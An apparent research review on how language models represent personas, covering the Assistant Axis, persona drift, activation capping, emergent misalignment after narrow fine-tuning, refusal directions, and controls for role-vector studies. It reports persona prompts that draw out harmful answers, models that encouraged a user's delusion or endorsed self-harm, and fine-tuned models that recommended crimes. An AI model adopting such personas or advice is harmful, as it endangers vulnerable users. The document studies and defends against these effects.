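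Steering towards the Assistant made the models significantly less likely to give harmful answers. Lu and colleagues tested this with 1,100 prompts that assign a persona chosen to elicit such answers. Without steering, the prompts succeeded between 65% and 89% of the time. With steering, refusals rose only slightly, and only in some models. More often, the model engaged with the question but gave a harmless answer. For example, when Llama was playing an eco-extremist and was asked how to disrupt businesses, it suggested boycotts.

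### Drift in emotional and self-reflective conversations

A model can also move along the axis when nobody assigns it a role. Lu and colleagues had three other models play the user in conversations of up to 15 turns, with 100 conversations for each of four kinds of topic. The responses stayed near the Assistant's usual position when the user wanted help with coding or writing. They moved steadily away from that position when the user talked through emotional problems or pressed the model about its own nature. Lu and colleagues call this movement persona drift.

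A model's position relative to its default Assistant persona depends largely on what the user has just said, rather than on a gradual loss of the persona. A regression on an embedding of the user's latest message, a list of numbers that summarises its meaning, predicted the position of the next response with an R² between 0.53 and 0.77. The same embedding barely predicted how far the response had moved from the previous one (R² of 0.10). The model therefore drifts over a conversation partly because the user's messages become more intense. In one case, a user first assigned Qwen the role of a broker in inside information and later asked ordinary how-to questions, and the activations returned to the Assistant's range.

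The regression is also a rough version of Garg's floor. A small embedding model that is given neither the response nor the larger model's activations can account for more than half of the variation along the axis. Some of the rest may come from the response's vocabulary, because a reply to a grieving user contains different words from a reply about a software test.

Position on the axis does correlate with behaviour. In another experiment, the first turn assigned the model one of the 275 roles and asked a harmless question, and the second turn asked a harmful one. The further the first response was from the Assistant, the more often the second was harmful, with correlations between 0.39 and 0.52. Responses near the Assistant's end were very rarely followed by harmful ones. But distance alone doesn't show which character the model has adopted. An angel and a demon are about equally far from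 the Assistant, and the demon gives more harmful answers.

### Keeping activations within a range

Constant steering towards the Assistant may make a model less capable, so Lu and colleagues tried a lighter intervention, activation capping. Let u be the unit direction of the axis and p = u · h the activation's position along it. The researcher chooses a minimum τ, and the rule is

h′ = h + (τ − p)u if p is below τ, and h′ = h otherwise.

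With u = (1, 0) and τ = 2, the activation (0.5, 4) becomes (2, 4), while (3, 1) is unchanged. Lu and colleagues set τ close to the average for the Assistant's responses and applied the rule in 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80.

Capping reduced harmful responses to the persona prompts by nearly 60%, with no overall loss on four tests of instruction following, knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. Anthropic's summary for general readers gives the reduction as roughly 50%. Lu and colleagues used these same tests to choose the layers and the minimum from many combinations, so performance on new prompts may be somewhat worse.

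They also replayed some conversations that had gone badly. In one, a simulated user believed they were awakening Qwen's consciousness and mentioned that their family was worried. Qwen told them, "You are a pioneer of the new kind of mind." With capping, Qwen hedged and no longer encouraged the belief. In another, Llama had endorsed a user's wish to leave the world behind. With capping, it recognised the signs of distress and suggested contact with other people. These are single cases, but a change of tone alone would not easily explain them, because the advice changed too.

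### Where the persona comes from

Post-training teaches a model to play the Assistant, but the axis seems to exist before post-training. Lu and colleagues ran responses from the chat version of Gemma through its base model, repeated the component analysis, and found nearly identical components. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because both models processed the same text. A ghost's monologue and an analyst's report differ in so many ways that any competent language model would represent them differently, whether or not it represented the Assistant as a concept.

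Lu and colleagues used the chat models' axis to steer the base versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B as they completed phrases such as "My job is to". When steered towards the Assistant, the models more often described supportive professionals, such as therapists and consultants, and less often described speakers with a religious purpose. They also described themselves more often as friendly, kind or helpful. Lu and colleagues conclude that post-training builds the Assistant largely from helpful human characters that the base model already represents, and adds other associations, such as being an AI.

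Moskvoretskii and colleagues traced individual traits further back, through 17 checkpoints from the pretraining of OLMo-3-7B. Base models don't reliably follow instructions, so the researchers replaced the system prompt with a description of a man called Alex as, for example, malicious or kind. They then had the model continue a sentence such as "If Alex found his neighbor's lost wallet". They computed vectors for four traits: evil, sycophantic, impolite and humorous.

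The first usable vectors appeared within 0.22% of pretraining, after roughly 13 billion tokens. Before that, the model's text was too incoherent to use or didn't show the trait, so the representations could have formed earlier. The traits developed at different rates: steering for evil reached its full effect almost immediately, while humour was barely steerable even at the end of pretraining. The earliest vectors had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with the final ones, yet vectors from early checkpoints could steer the finished chat model. A second model, Apertus-8B, gave broadly similar results, although its first public checkpoint is at 1.4% of training.

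Moskvoretskii and colleagues compared the vectors with two controls of the same strength: a random direction, and a difference of means recomputed after randomly flipping the labels of the responses. The real vectors had three to ten times the effect of either control. This rules out the possibility that any disturbance of the model, or any split of the same responses, would raise the scores. The comparison can't separate a persona from its style, because shuffling the labels destroys both, so a direction for violent vocabulary would also pass both controls.

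Their examples suggest this concern is real. When steered for evil at 21 billion tokens, the model completed a sentence about how Alex would deal with business competitors with the claim that the only way to get rid of them was to kill them. It then described killing and maiming in "the world of the living". The judge gave this 89.5 out of 100 for evil, but it reads like a fragment of fantasy fiction and shows little sign of a character with motives.

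For evil, they also computed separate vectors from descriptions of Alex, dialogues and short stories. The three vectors had pairwise cosine similarities below 0.5, so much of each is probably specific to its genre. Still, each one raised evil in the other two kinds of text, although the dialogue vector's effect on stories wasn't statistically significant. Part of each vector is therefore independent of genre, and that part could represent malice or a vocabulary of cruelty that all three genres share.

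### Assistant features inside assigned personas

When a chat model plays a teacher or a dog, the new character could replace the Assistant, or the Assistant could be playing the character. Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues tested this in *Many Are My Names* (2026), using sparse autoencoder features in Gemma-3-4B. They compared the default Assistant with four assigned personas (a janitor called Jamy, an English teacher called Jane, a factory robot and a dog called Poppy) and with characters in stories that the model wrote on request. The user expressed one of 25 emotions in the Assistant and persona settings, and a character did so in the stories.

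They recorded features at the tokens between the user's turn and the model's, and at the words "you" and "I". They discarded features that were rarely active or equally active everywhere. At the tokens between turns, they also discarded features that switched off when "You are" became "You're" or "Respond as", which was a mild test of whether a feature depended on wording. This left between 108 and 225 features at each of three layers. To find out what each feature did, they steered with it and had another model compare the results.

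Fifteen features made other speakers more like the Assistant. Some added typical behaviour, such as offering help, and others made a persona describe itself as an AI. The behavioural features were active in an average of 82% of samples from the default Assistant and 57% from the personas, but in at most about 2% of the stories. One feature that makes the model validate the user's feelings was active in at least 99.5% of samples for the Assistant and for every persona, including the dog. Danilov and colleagues conclude that an assigned persona keeps a core of the Assistant and adds its own content, whereas a story character lacks that core.

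The samples allow a simpler explanation. Many of the messages to the Assistant and to the personas were identical apart from the system prompt and came from upset or excited users, while the story requests came from users who wanted a story. A feature for comforting the user would be active in the first two settings and not the third because only the first two contained someone to comfort. Stories in which a character has to answer the same upset messages would be a fairer comparison. The features for being an AI are harder to explain this way. One that represents Gemma as Google's language model was active in 11% to 68% of the samples, depending on the persona, although nothing in "You are Jane, an English teacher" mentions an AI.

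Danilov and colleagues also found that one character can sound most like the Assistant while another shares more of its identity. Jane was the most similar to the Assistant in features for tone and subject matter, but the features for the Assistant's traits and identity were strongest in the robot.

Another feature separates the detached Assistant from a speaker fully immersed in a character. It was active in every story and in at least 97.5% of samples for three of the personas, but in 45% for Jane and only 4% for the default Assistant. When users expressed stress, it was active in 23% of the Assistant's samples, and the Assistant sometimes became theatrical and added stage directions. Gemma became theatrical immediately, while Llama-3.1-8B did so over several turns. This may be the same change that Lu and colleagues measured as drift.

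### Broad misbehaviour after narrow training

The strongest evidence that persona representations matter for behaviour comes from fine-tuning, which is further training on a small, specialised dataset. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues found that GPT-4o gave malicious answers to unrelated questions after fine-tuning on insecure code, an effect they called emergent misalignment. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) produced the same effect with 6,000 examples of bad advice in any one of several fields, including health, law and car maintenance. After training on bad advice about cars, for instance, the model suggested that someone who needed money quickly rob a bank.

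Wang and colleagues at OpenAI trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features on GPT-4o. They steered with each of the 1,000 features whose activity had risen most after the harmful fine-tuning. The ten with the strongest effects could produce misaligned answers in the original model and reduce them in the fine-tuned ones. The most effective, which they called the toxic persona feature, was active on speech by morally questionable characters and on prompts that assign the model a rule-breaking persona. The increase in its activity distinguished every misaligned model they examined from every aligned one. Its activity also rose when only 5% of the training examples were bad, although the model still gave no misaligned answers in the usual test.

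"Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment" proposes that pretraining gives a model many personas, some of them malicious, and that fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens a persona that would give such advice. This is an easy way to predict the examples, but it also brings out the rest of that persona's behaviour. Reinforcement learning had the same effect even though it gives the model only a numerical reward, which suggests that the training draws on something the model already has. Reasoning models trained this way sometimes referred to a "bad boy" persona in their written reasoning.

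But nine of the ten features have names that describe a tone or kind of writing: several kinds of sarcasm, fiction, understatement, scathing reviews and first-person narrative. Wang and colleagues group the sarcastic ones as sarcastic personas, and note that many of the ten track properties of long stretches of a document. The fine-tuned model could have learned to write bad advice as satire without representing anyone who gives it. Consistent with this, models trained on obviously wrong advice gave more absurd answers than models trained on subtly wrong advice, and showed higher activation of a feature for sarcasm in fiction. The toxic persona feature is harder to explain as tone alone, because steering with it made the model recommend illegal acts more often without making its facts less accurate.

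Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, repeated the comparison in four open models. Harmful fine-tuning strengthened features for sarcasm, deception and manipulation, and weakened features for safety and for the Assistant's identity. They searched a million web documents for the sources of the features that controlled misalignment and found recurring stories about villains and domination. The weakening of the identity features supports the idea that one character is displacing another. The documents are again equally consistent with the features representing a character or a genre.

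### What refusal may owe to the persona

Refusing harmful requests is one of the Assistant's most recognisable habits, so it is a useful case for studying what depends on the persona. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) treated refusal as a single concept with a single direction. One of its two measures counted a response as a refusal if it contained a stock phrase such as "I'm sorry" or "As an AI". That measure alone can't distinguish a decision to refuse from the words usually used to express it.

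Later work separates refusal from the judgement that a request is harmful. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* reports that steering a model along a harmfulness direction can make it interpret harmless instructions as harmful, while steering along the refusal direction tends to produce a refusal without changing that judgement. A post with the same title adds that a model may internally judge a request to be harmless and still refuse it. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) reports a cosine similarity of 0.16 between the two directions in the open model GPT-OSS. The different effects of steering are better evidence of separation than this figure, which is weak evidence on its own because the ordinary cosine predicted transfer between truth probes poorly and the two directions come from different tokens.

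Refusals also differ from one another. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed directions for 11 kinds of refusal, such as declining to help with crimes, to answer an incomplete question or to pretend to have a body. The directions typically had cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6. Steering strongly along almost any of them made models refuse nearly everything, including harmless requests. The stated reason depended on the direction, and could be a moral objection, a statement that the model isn't human, or confusion about the question. The refusals shared a small core of sparse autoencoder features, and each kind added features of its own.

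Joad and colleagues checked whether these differences came from the topics of the prompts. They rewrote prompts to keep the topic but invite another kind of refusal, then recomputed the direction. When they steered with the direction from unsafe requests rewritten as requests beyond the model's abilities, 26 of 50 refusals cited the model's limits, compared with 6 without steering. Of the other five rewrites, two had no such effect and three changed the count by 4 to 7 refusals, which could be chance.

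Zhong and Li (2026), in *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, intervened at different layers of two small chat models. They conclude that earlier layers compute whether to refuse, and that persona representations in late layers influence whether the response expresses that decision. The directions for the persona, refusal and the Assistant Axis were all fairly close to perpendicular (the largest cosine in magnitude between any two was −0.28), so the influence isn't simply one direction cancelling another. Their conclusion also fits Lu and colleagues' finding that steering towards the Assistant made answers harmless without producing many more refusals.

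However, Zhong and Li studied the trait of compliance, which is by definition nearly the opposite of refusal. Its influence on refusal therefore doesn't show that personas such as a lawyer or a poet also influence refusal. A direction derived from prompts about compliance could equally represent a policy for answering requests rather than a character.

### A character or a way of writing

Moskvoretskii and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has defined "persona" precisely, and that researchers use it interchangeably with "trait", "role" and "character". This makes it hard to say what would count as finding one in a model. A modest definition would treat a persona as a representation that controls many of a speaker's choices together, across topics, including choices unrelated to tone, whereas a direction for style would control only the wording.

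Adding a direction to a model's internal representations can change how it words a refusal without changing its decision to refuse. In *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable*, Khindkar and Povarova (2026) gave Gemma-2-9B requests to disclose its instructions, which it normally declines by saying that it is a language model. When they added a direction computed from harmful requests, the model still refused more than 80% of the time, but words such as "harmful" and "illegal" rose from 2.6 to 10.4 per 100 tokens, compared with at most 2.2 for random directions. The experiment used only ten prompts, and the reverse intervention had a much smaller effect.

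The Assistant Axis does more than this. Moving along it changes the advice a model gives to a user in distress and whether it answers a harmful question. But nearly all of this evidence comes from free text, where a change of style could itself change the content. Once a model has begun a reply in the voice of a prophet, bad advice may well be the most probable continuation, whatever the model represents about its own identity.

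One way to remove that route would be to steer along the axis while the model answers with a single letter, for example to choose between two actions in a dilemma. A letter has no tone, and the model has not yet written anything that could affect its choice. The axis would be representing more than style if steering along it shifted these choices in the same way as prompting the model to take on the same roles, and steering along a direction computed from formal and poetic versions of the same text did not.

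## Assigned roles: separating the role from the wording of the prompt

Telling a model that it is a lawyer gives it a role, but it also changes the words the model processes and the topic and style of its answer. A researcher therefore can't attribute the whole shift in activations to the role. Limiting answers to a single letter would remove style from a steering test, but the steering direction would still come from prompts with different wording.

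### A two-by-two example

Suppose a probe scores prompts for two roles, A and B, and the researcher writes each prompt with and without quotation marks.

| | Plain | Quoted |
|---|---|---|
| Role A | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| Role B | 0.5 | 1.5 |

Changing the role from B to A raises the score by 1.5 in either format, and adding quotation marks raises it by 1.0 for either role. If the researcher had only quoted prompts for A and only plain ones for B, the gap would be 3.0 − 0.5 = 2.5. Any role effect and format effect that add up to 2.5 would produce the same gap, even if the role effect were 0. Collecting more prompts of the same kind would measure the gap more precisely, but it would not show how much of it comes from the role and how much from the quotation marks.

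In the other two cells, A is plain and B is quoted, and the gap is 2.0 − 1.5 = 0.5, which is the role effect minus the format effect. Averaging the two gaps gives the role effect, (2.5 + 0.5) / 2 = 1.5, and half their difference gives the format effect, (2.5 − 0.5) / 2 = 1.0. An experiment that measures all four cells has a crossed design.

One can also train a probe on one pairing of role and format and test it on the opposite pairing. In the example, the probe would still score A above B, by 0.5. If the role effect were 1.0 and the format effect 1.5, the training gap would again be 2.5, but the test gap would be −0.5, so the probe would rank the roles in the wrong order.

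### Instructions and data, plain and quoted

Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Readable Before Actionable*, studied a different kind of role, namely whether a passage is an instruction to carry out or data to process. They crossed this role with format. In their example, the words "Calculate 24 plus 76" appear with or without quotation marks after either "Execute this request" or "Summarize this note". They combined 60 such passages with six sets of phrasings, two roles and two formats, which gave 1,440 prompts for each model. A linear probe decoded the role from the last token before the model's response.

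For comparison, they trained a classifier without activations, using only seven features of the text's form, such as its length, its punctuation and whether the passage was quoted. The table gives the AUROC in three tests.

| Test | Probe, Qwen-2.5-7B | Probe, Llama-3.1-8B | Seven surface features |
|---|---|---|---|
| New passages | 0.962 | 0.955 | 0.534 |
| New phrasings | 0.951 | 0.943 | 0.521 |
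| Pairing of role and format reversed | 0.924 | 0.918 | 0.508 |

Individual words might explain the probes' success, though length and quotation marks clearly don't. The surface classifier's features don't include which words a prompt contains, and "execute" and "summarize" reveal the correct label. Testing on new phrasings only partly rules this out, because the model represents "perform" and "execute" similarly even before the first layer. Prompts such as "Execute this, don't summarize it" and "Summarize this, don't execute it" would remove the cue, since they contain the same words.

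The score of 0.508 is also a little odd. If quotation marks had strongly predicted the role in training, the surface classifier should have learned to rely on them and scored far below 0.5 when the pairing reversed. A score near chance suggests that the classifier never learned the pairing, so the reversal may have been a weaker test than it seems.

Pairing every role with every style in the data also doesn't guarantee that the model represents the two separately. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) trained probes on identical passages under different speaker labels. On new text, the probes classified passages by style even when the label gave a different role. A model may use one direction for both role and style, in which case there is no separate role direction to find at that place in the model.

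### Six occupations and ninety shared questions

Sampedro Mazon, Yoon and Saad (2026), in *What Roles Do System Prompts Really Assign?*, studied six roles in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct: a mergers and acquisitions lawyer, a professor of corporate law, a general professor, an administrative assistant, a competitive athlete and a cashier. Two pairs were deliberately similar. The lawyer and the law professor share a field but take different attitudes to it, while the two professors share an academic outlook but differ in subject.

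Each role's prompt described the habits and reasoning typical of the job. The model answered the same 90 questions in every role, so the topics did not differ between roles. For each role, 15 questions came from its own field and 75 from the fields of the other five. As the cashier, for example, the model also answered questions about mergers. A judge model scored each answer from 0 to 3 for how well it expressed the role, and only coherent answers that scored 2 or 3 were used to compute the vectors.

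For each question q, Sampedro Mazon and colleagues subtracted the activation under the model's default prompt from the activation under the role prompt:

d(q) = h_role(q) − h_default(q).

The role vector is a weighted average of these differences. The 15 questions from the role's own field together get the same weight as the other 75, and answers that scored 3 get more weight than answers that scored 2.

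They repeated the extraction 30 times per role. When the models generated text with some randomness, vectors for the same role had an average pairwise cosine similarity of about 0.9 or higher. Every vector was also closer to the average for its own role than to the average for any other, even for close pairs such as the lawyer and the law professor, which were about 50° apart in Qwen and 37° apart in Llama.

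This shows that the vectors don't depend on chance variation in sampling, but it provides little evidence about whether they depend on the prompts' wording. Each role kept its own prompt across the 30 extractions, so any effect of the wording on the activations would recur every time. Two differently worded prompts would also give separable vectors if the model represented only the words and not the roles.

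Comparing vectors across fields helps separate role from topic. In Qwen, a role's vector from questions in its own field and its vector from questions in other fields had a cosine similarity of 0.79, compared with 0.37 when the two vectors came from different roles. In Llama, the figures were 0.77 and 0.55. The vectors therefore reflect more than the subject of the question. Llama's cashier was an exception, since at one setting only 10% of its vectors from other fields were closest to the cashier's own-field average.

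### Steering compared with prompting

To test whether the vectors influence behaviour, Sampedro Mazon and colleagues added them to the activations while the model wrote its answer. They counted an answer as a success if it was coherent and scored 3 out of 3 for the role. The table shows how many percentage points each method added to the unsteered model's success rate, at the setting where steering worked best for each model.

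| Method | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Random direction of the same size | 2.4 | −0.9 |
| Role vector | 22.8 | 7.0 |
| Role prompt | 25.4 | 27.0 |
| Role prompt and weaker role vector | 33.2 | 34.6 |

The role vector has a real effect in both models, since the random directions made no significant difference. But steering alone never clearly beat the prompt. In Qwen, the two were close overall only because most questions came from outside the role's field, where the vector succeeded in 27.3% of cases and the prompt in 25.6%. Within the field, the prompt succeeded in 80.0% of cases and the vector in 55.6%. Qwen's steered role also faded at about the same rate as the prompted one in 30-turn conversations.

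The vectors pushed answers towards a particular role. In Qwen, steering towards one role slightly lowered the success rate on the criteria for the other five. A judge guessing the role from the answer was right 36.9% of the time with steering, 37.8% with prompting and 17.0% with neither, where chance is 16.7%. However, judges recognise a role from what an answer says, so a direction that represented the vocabulary of corporate lawyers, but not the role itself, would probably pass these tests too.

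Llama's vectors were about as stable as Qwen's, but they worked only weakly, and only when the model always chose its most probable token. To check whether the problem was specific to roles, Sampedro Mazon and colleagues built a vector for answering in French in the same way. It produced clean, coherent French in up to 76.7% of Qwen's answers but in none of Llama's, where it changed the language but made the text incoherent. Llama's weak result therefore probably reflects how this type of steering works on that model, not how the model represents occupations.

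### What the subtraction leaves in

Subtracting the activation under the default prompt removes anything the two runs share. As a rough approximation,

activation under the role prompt ≈ question + role + wording of the role prompt,

activation under the default prompt ≈ question + wording of the default prompt.

The question cancels, but the difference still contains the role and the wording of the role prompt, minus the wording of the default prompt.

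The last of these is a known problem in Qwen. Its default prompt includes a line that tells the model who it is, and the role prompts replace that line. Sampedro Mazon and colleagues acknowledge that the vectors may partly represent the line's absence. Llama's default prompt had no such line, only a single sentence about the length and layout of the answer, so the subtraction compares a prompt that describes a person with one that doesn't.

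The six vectors also share a large component. Their average direction accounts for 36% to 76% of each vector's squared length in Qwen and 65% to 84% in Llama. This shared part could represent adopting any role, and Sampedro Mazon and colleagues suggest comparing it with the Assistant Axis. It could equally represent features that all six prompts have and the default prompt lacks. They found that answer length explains little of it, but its content is otherwise unknown.

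Subtracting the average of the six vectors from each one removes the part they share. Steering Qwen with only the role-specific part raised the success rate by 16.9 points, while steering with only the shared part raised it by 4.4. Most of the steering effect therefore doesn't come from the missing identity line or anything else the six prompts have in common. However, the role-specific part still includes the effect of wording that appears in only one prompt.

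Removing the average also widened the angle between the lawyer and law professor vectors, from about 50° to nearly 80° in Qwen. This is weak evidence that the model represents the two jobs differently, because the subtraction itself spreads vectors out. Six vectors of equal length that add up to zero are on average about 100° apart, whatever they represent.

The wording of the answers also affects the vectors. Depending on the setting, 20% to 28% of the answers used to build Llama's vectors named the role outright, with phrases such as "As a corporate M&A lawyer". Rebuilding the vectors without those answers changed them only slightly (the cosine similarity with the originals was at least 0.945), and every vector still matched its own role.

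The phrases mattered more when the judge had to guess the role. On questions from outside the role's field, prompting Llama had beaten steering it by 31.6 points, but the lead shrank to 10.3 points when neither answer named the role.

Dropping the answers that name the role doesn't remove subtler differences, such as a lawyer's habit of listing risks. The researchers could remove those by having the model read one fixed answer under both prompts. The answer would then cancel along with the question, and any remaining difference would come from the prompt.

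### Several wordings of one role

Averaging over several phrasings of a role prompt should reduce the effect of any one phrasing. Lu and colleagues used five prompts for each role on their map. Wang, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM Reasoning through Interpretable Role-Playing Steering*, also used several, specifically to avoid fitting a single prompt. They gave three models the role of a mathematics teacher for arithmetic problems or a quiz contestant for general knowledge. They then combined the 15 sparse autoencoder features that the role prompts raised the most into a steering vector. They left punctuation and very common words out of the averages because role prompts contain many of them.

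The vector improved accuracy over ordinary prompting in 25 of 27 comparisons. It also beat the best of the five role prompts in 17 of the 27, which makes it doubtful that the vector represents the role. If the vector made the model act as a quiz contestant, it should have had roughly the same effect as telling the model to be one. But in Llama-3.1-8B, the role prompt lowered accuracy in seven of nine settings, while the vector raised it in all nine. On general knowledge questions without worked examples, accuracy was 31.9% with ordinary prompting, 27.3% with the role prompt and 39.8% with the vector. The vector may instead strengthen some part of the role prompts that helps with reasoning, such as the instruction to solve problems systematically.

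Five prompts for a mathematics teacher will all mention mathematics or teaching, so averaging them can't remove the vocabulary they share. A stricter test is to change the words after choosing a direction or feature. Zhang, Wang and Su (2026) did this for personality traits in *From Representations to Behaviors*, where they warn that directions from contrasting prompts may mainly reflect words and syntax. For each trait, they wrote 500 pairs of short texts, with one text describing a strong expression of the trait and the other a weak expression in the same situation. They picked one sparse autoencoder feature per trait, then rewrote all the texts with different vocabulary and sentence structure.

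The table shows in how many of the 500 texts each feature was active.

| Trait | Original texts, strong / weak | Rewritten texts, strong / weak |
|---|---|---|
| Agreeableness | 202 / 45 | 224 / 64 |
| Conscientiousness | 347 / 31 | 349 / 20 |
| Extraversion | 429 / 110 | 446 / 148 |
| Neuroticism | 322 / 48 | 252 / 101 |
| Openness | 234 / 102 | 208 / 113 |

The features for the first three traits hardly depend on the original wording. For neuroticism, the difference between strong and weak fell from 274 texts to 151, so a good part of the original difference may have come from particular words. Zhang and colleagues count all five as robust because each difference stayed above 80, the threshold they used to select features. But the feature for agreeableness responds to expressions of empathy and compassion, and a rewritten text about a kind reaction still has to describe kindness. To show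 that the features detect more than related vocabulary, one would also have to test the rewritten texts with a classifier based on word meanings.

### Changing a single word

A different approach is to keep the prompt almost identical across roles. In *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching*, Poonia and Jain (2025) gave small Llama and Qwen models system prompts that described a student and differed in only one token, as in "good student" and "Asian student". The models answered multiple-choice questions from a broad knowledge test, so the format and style of the answers were also fixed.

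Negative identities such as "bad student" lowered the probability of the right answer by only about 0.3 percentage points compared with positive ones. Because this effect was so small, Poonia and Jain selected questions that the model answered correctly with one identity and incorrectly with another. They patched activations, one component at a time, from the correct run into the incorrect run and measured how much the right answer's score rose relative to the other options.

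In the smallest Llama model, the MLPs in the first three layers and the attention in layers 9 to 11 had the largest effects. Patching the first MLP only at the identity word worked nearly as well as patching it at every token, and the effect of patching that word faded quickly in later layers. Poonia and Jain conclude that the early MLPs turn the identity word into a richer representation of the persona, which attention in the middle layers then uses. Editing a place name in the nested-category experiments likewise worked only in the early layers.

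The location is plausible, but the first-layer result follows almost directly from the experiment's design. The two prompts differ in a single token, so at the first layer almost all the difference between the runs is at that token. Replacing the first MLP's output there is close to replacing the word. The experiment traces how the effect of changing a word reaches the answer, and it would give the same result if the model associated "Asian" with certain answers without adopting any identity.

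The choice of word pairs partly helps to separate the role from the wording. Patching between "good" and "sharp" had less effect than patching between other pairs, which suggests that the word's meaning matters as well as the word itself. But the pattern was weaker for "bad" and "dumb", and words with similar meanings also have similar embeddings before any layer runs. A better comparison would include many such synonyms, plus words that change the prompt without describing the student, such as "Tuesday" in "Tuesday student". A single word was also enough to change the answers to these questions, so many were probably near-ties that a small disturbance could tip either way. Testing random changes of the same size would show how much of the effect is due to that.

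### Effects that change with the wording

If a role had one representation that every wording activated equally, its effects on behaviour should be about the same under any wording. In *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested something close to this using only the outputs of seven pairs of open models, each a base model and its post-trained version. Each prompt stated one attribute of a person, such as how much risk they accept, and asked a question with two possible answers. They measured an attribute's effect as the change in the log-odds of the first answer when the attribute's stated value changed.

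They measured 57 attributes on three kinds of question: opinions, decisions and social judgements. Post-training changed the effects unevenly. In OLMo-3 it strengthened 157 of the 171 combinations of attribute and question type but weakened gender in all three types. Zhou and colleagues described each change by a gain g, so that

effect after post-training ≈ g × effect before.

The gains were fitted on 181 questions and then used to predict the effects on 45 new ones. In OLMo-3, using a separate gain for each combination reduced the typical error by about 4% compared with using a single gain. The improvement was statistically significant in two of the seven pairs, so the individual gains are predictable to some extent, but they improve the predictions only slightly.

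The gains often failed to carry over to a new wording. Zhou and colleagues fitted gains on two prompt templates and applied them to another with different wording, allowing one overall adjustment of strength. In all six pairs tested, gains fitted on the new wording predicted better. In three, the old gains did worse than a single gain for everything. Changing only the worked examples in the prompt hurt predictions less, and the old gains were still useful in four of the six pairs. They also remained useful in a smaller test with five countries as context.

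Nearly all the agreement between the old and new gains comes from their common average. Their correlations were between 0.97 and 0.99 by the usual measure, which doesn't subtract the average, but fell to between 0.15 and 0.63 when it was subtracted. Suppose that post-training multiplies the effect of risk tolerance by 1.1 and the effect of gender by 0.9 under one wording, and that the two numbers swap under another. Without subtracting the average, the two sets of gains have a correlation of 0.98. But if both attributes start with an effect of 1, using the old gains with the best overall adjustment gives about four times the squared error of using 1.0 for both. Role vectors with a large shared part can mislead in the same way, since their cosine similarity will be high even if the parts specific to each role disagree.

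However, the original template used statements such as "You accept moderate risk", while the new one described a respondent and asked which answer that person would select. Predicting someone else's answer is arguably a different task from answering as that person, so some of the failure may come from a real change of role, and a plain paraphrase might have done better.

Effects also shrank when the prompt included more details about the person. In the base models, a single trait within a full profile had only 2% to 10% of the effect it had alone. Most of the influence of a role prompt several paragraphs long may therefore come from parts other than the job title.

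The direction of an effect may carry over between prompt wordings better than its size. *Personas Differ from Native-Language Generation* (2026) compared the advice models gave when prompted to act as a native speaker of a language with the advice they gave in that language, using 12 languages and three wordings of the persona. Under all three wordings, the persona's advice favoured confrontation more and gave less support for changing one's behaviour. But the size and statistical significance of several other differences depended on the wording.

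### Controls for a claim about a role

No single control rules out every alternative explanation, so a convincing claim needs several. The table lists which explanations each control rules out and which remain.

| Control | Rules out | Could still explain the result |
|---|---|---|
| Same questions for every role | Topic of the question | Topics the model brings up itself |
| Same answer text under every prompt | Vocabulary and style of the answer | Wording of the prompt |
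| New wordings of the role at test time | Quirks of one prompt | Vocabulary that all the wordings share |
| Role crossed with vocabulary | Typical words of the role | Cues left uncrossed, such as length |
| Predictor that sees only the prompt's words | Roles that are obvious from the words | Inference by simple association |
| Random direction of the same size | General disturbance of the model | A direction for style |
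| Scoring on the other roles' criteria | A general shift towards role-play | Vocabulary of the particular job |
| One-letter answers during steering | An effect through the answer's style | Wording in the prompts behind the vector |

A random direction is not always a neutral control. Moskvoretskii and colleagues found that random directions and vectors from shuffled labels usually lowered the sycophancy score. A researcher therefore has to compare the real vector's effect with that of the random ones, rather than with zero.

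The most direct remedy for the lawyer problem is to vary the role and its vocabulary separately, which the study of occupations could do with a few more prompts. One prompt would describe a lawyer in everyday words, as someone who helps companies agree on the terms when one buys another. Another would describe a novelist whose books are full of contracts, plaintiffs and litigation. The model would read the same answers under both prompts, and the researchers would compare each resulting vector with the one from the original lawyer prompt. The original vector should be closer to the plainly described lawyer's if it represents the role, and closer to the novelist's if it represents legal vocabulary.

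## Factuality during role-play: when a direction changes its meaning

A model can take on a role without a prompt that assigns one. If a user keeps asking a chatbot about its inner life, it may gradually start replying as a character who claims to be conscious. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested how such conversations affect a truth probe, mainly in Gemma 3 27B. After a few turns, a probe trained on simple facts scored wrong answers above right ones, mostly for questions about the subject of the conversation.

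### Balanced questions and the margin

The researchers had a language model write yes/no questions and then rewrite each one so that the opposite answer was correct. Generic questions covered basic science and the model's identity, such as "Can sound travel through the vacuum of space?" Topic questions were about the subject of a particular conversation, such as "Do you experience qualia?" (qualia are subjective experiences). The researchers counted "No" as the factual answer to that question, which is debatable.

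Gemma processed every question twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No", and the researchers recorded the activation at the answer token. Because they supplied the answers, they could see how the model represents both, including the one it wouldn't give. They fitted a logistic regression to 90% of the generic questions and tested it on the rest. If φ(q, a) is the probe's score for answer a to question q, then

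margin = sum over all questions of [φ(q, factual answer) − φ(q, non-factual answer)].

Suppose there are two topic questions, "Do you experience qualia?" and "Do you lack subjective experience?", and the factual answers are "No" and "Yes".

| | Factual answer | Non-factual answer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qualia, before the conversation | 2.0 | −1.0 | 3.0 |
| Lack of experience, before | 1.5 | −1.0 | 2.5 |
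| Qualia, after the conversation | −1.5 | 0.5 | −2.0 |
| Lack of experience, after | −1.0 | 0.0 | −1.0 |

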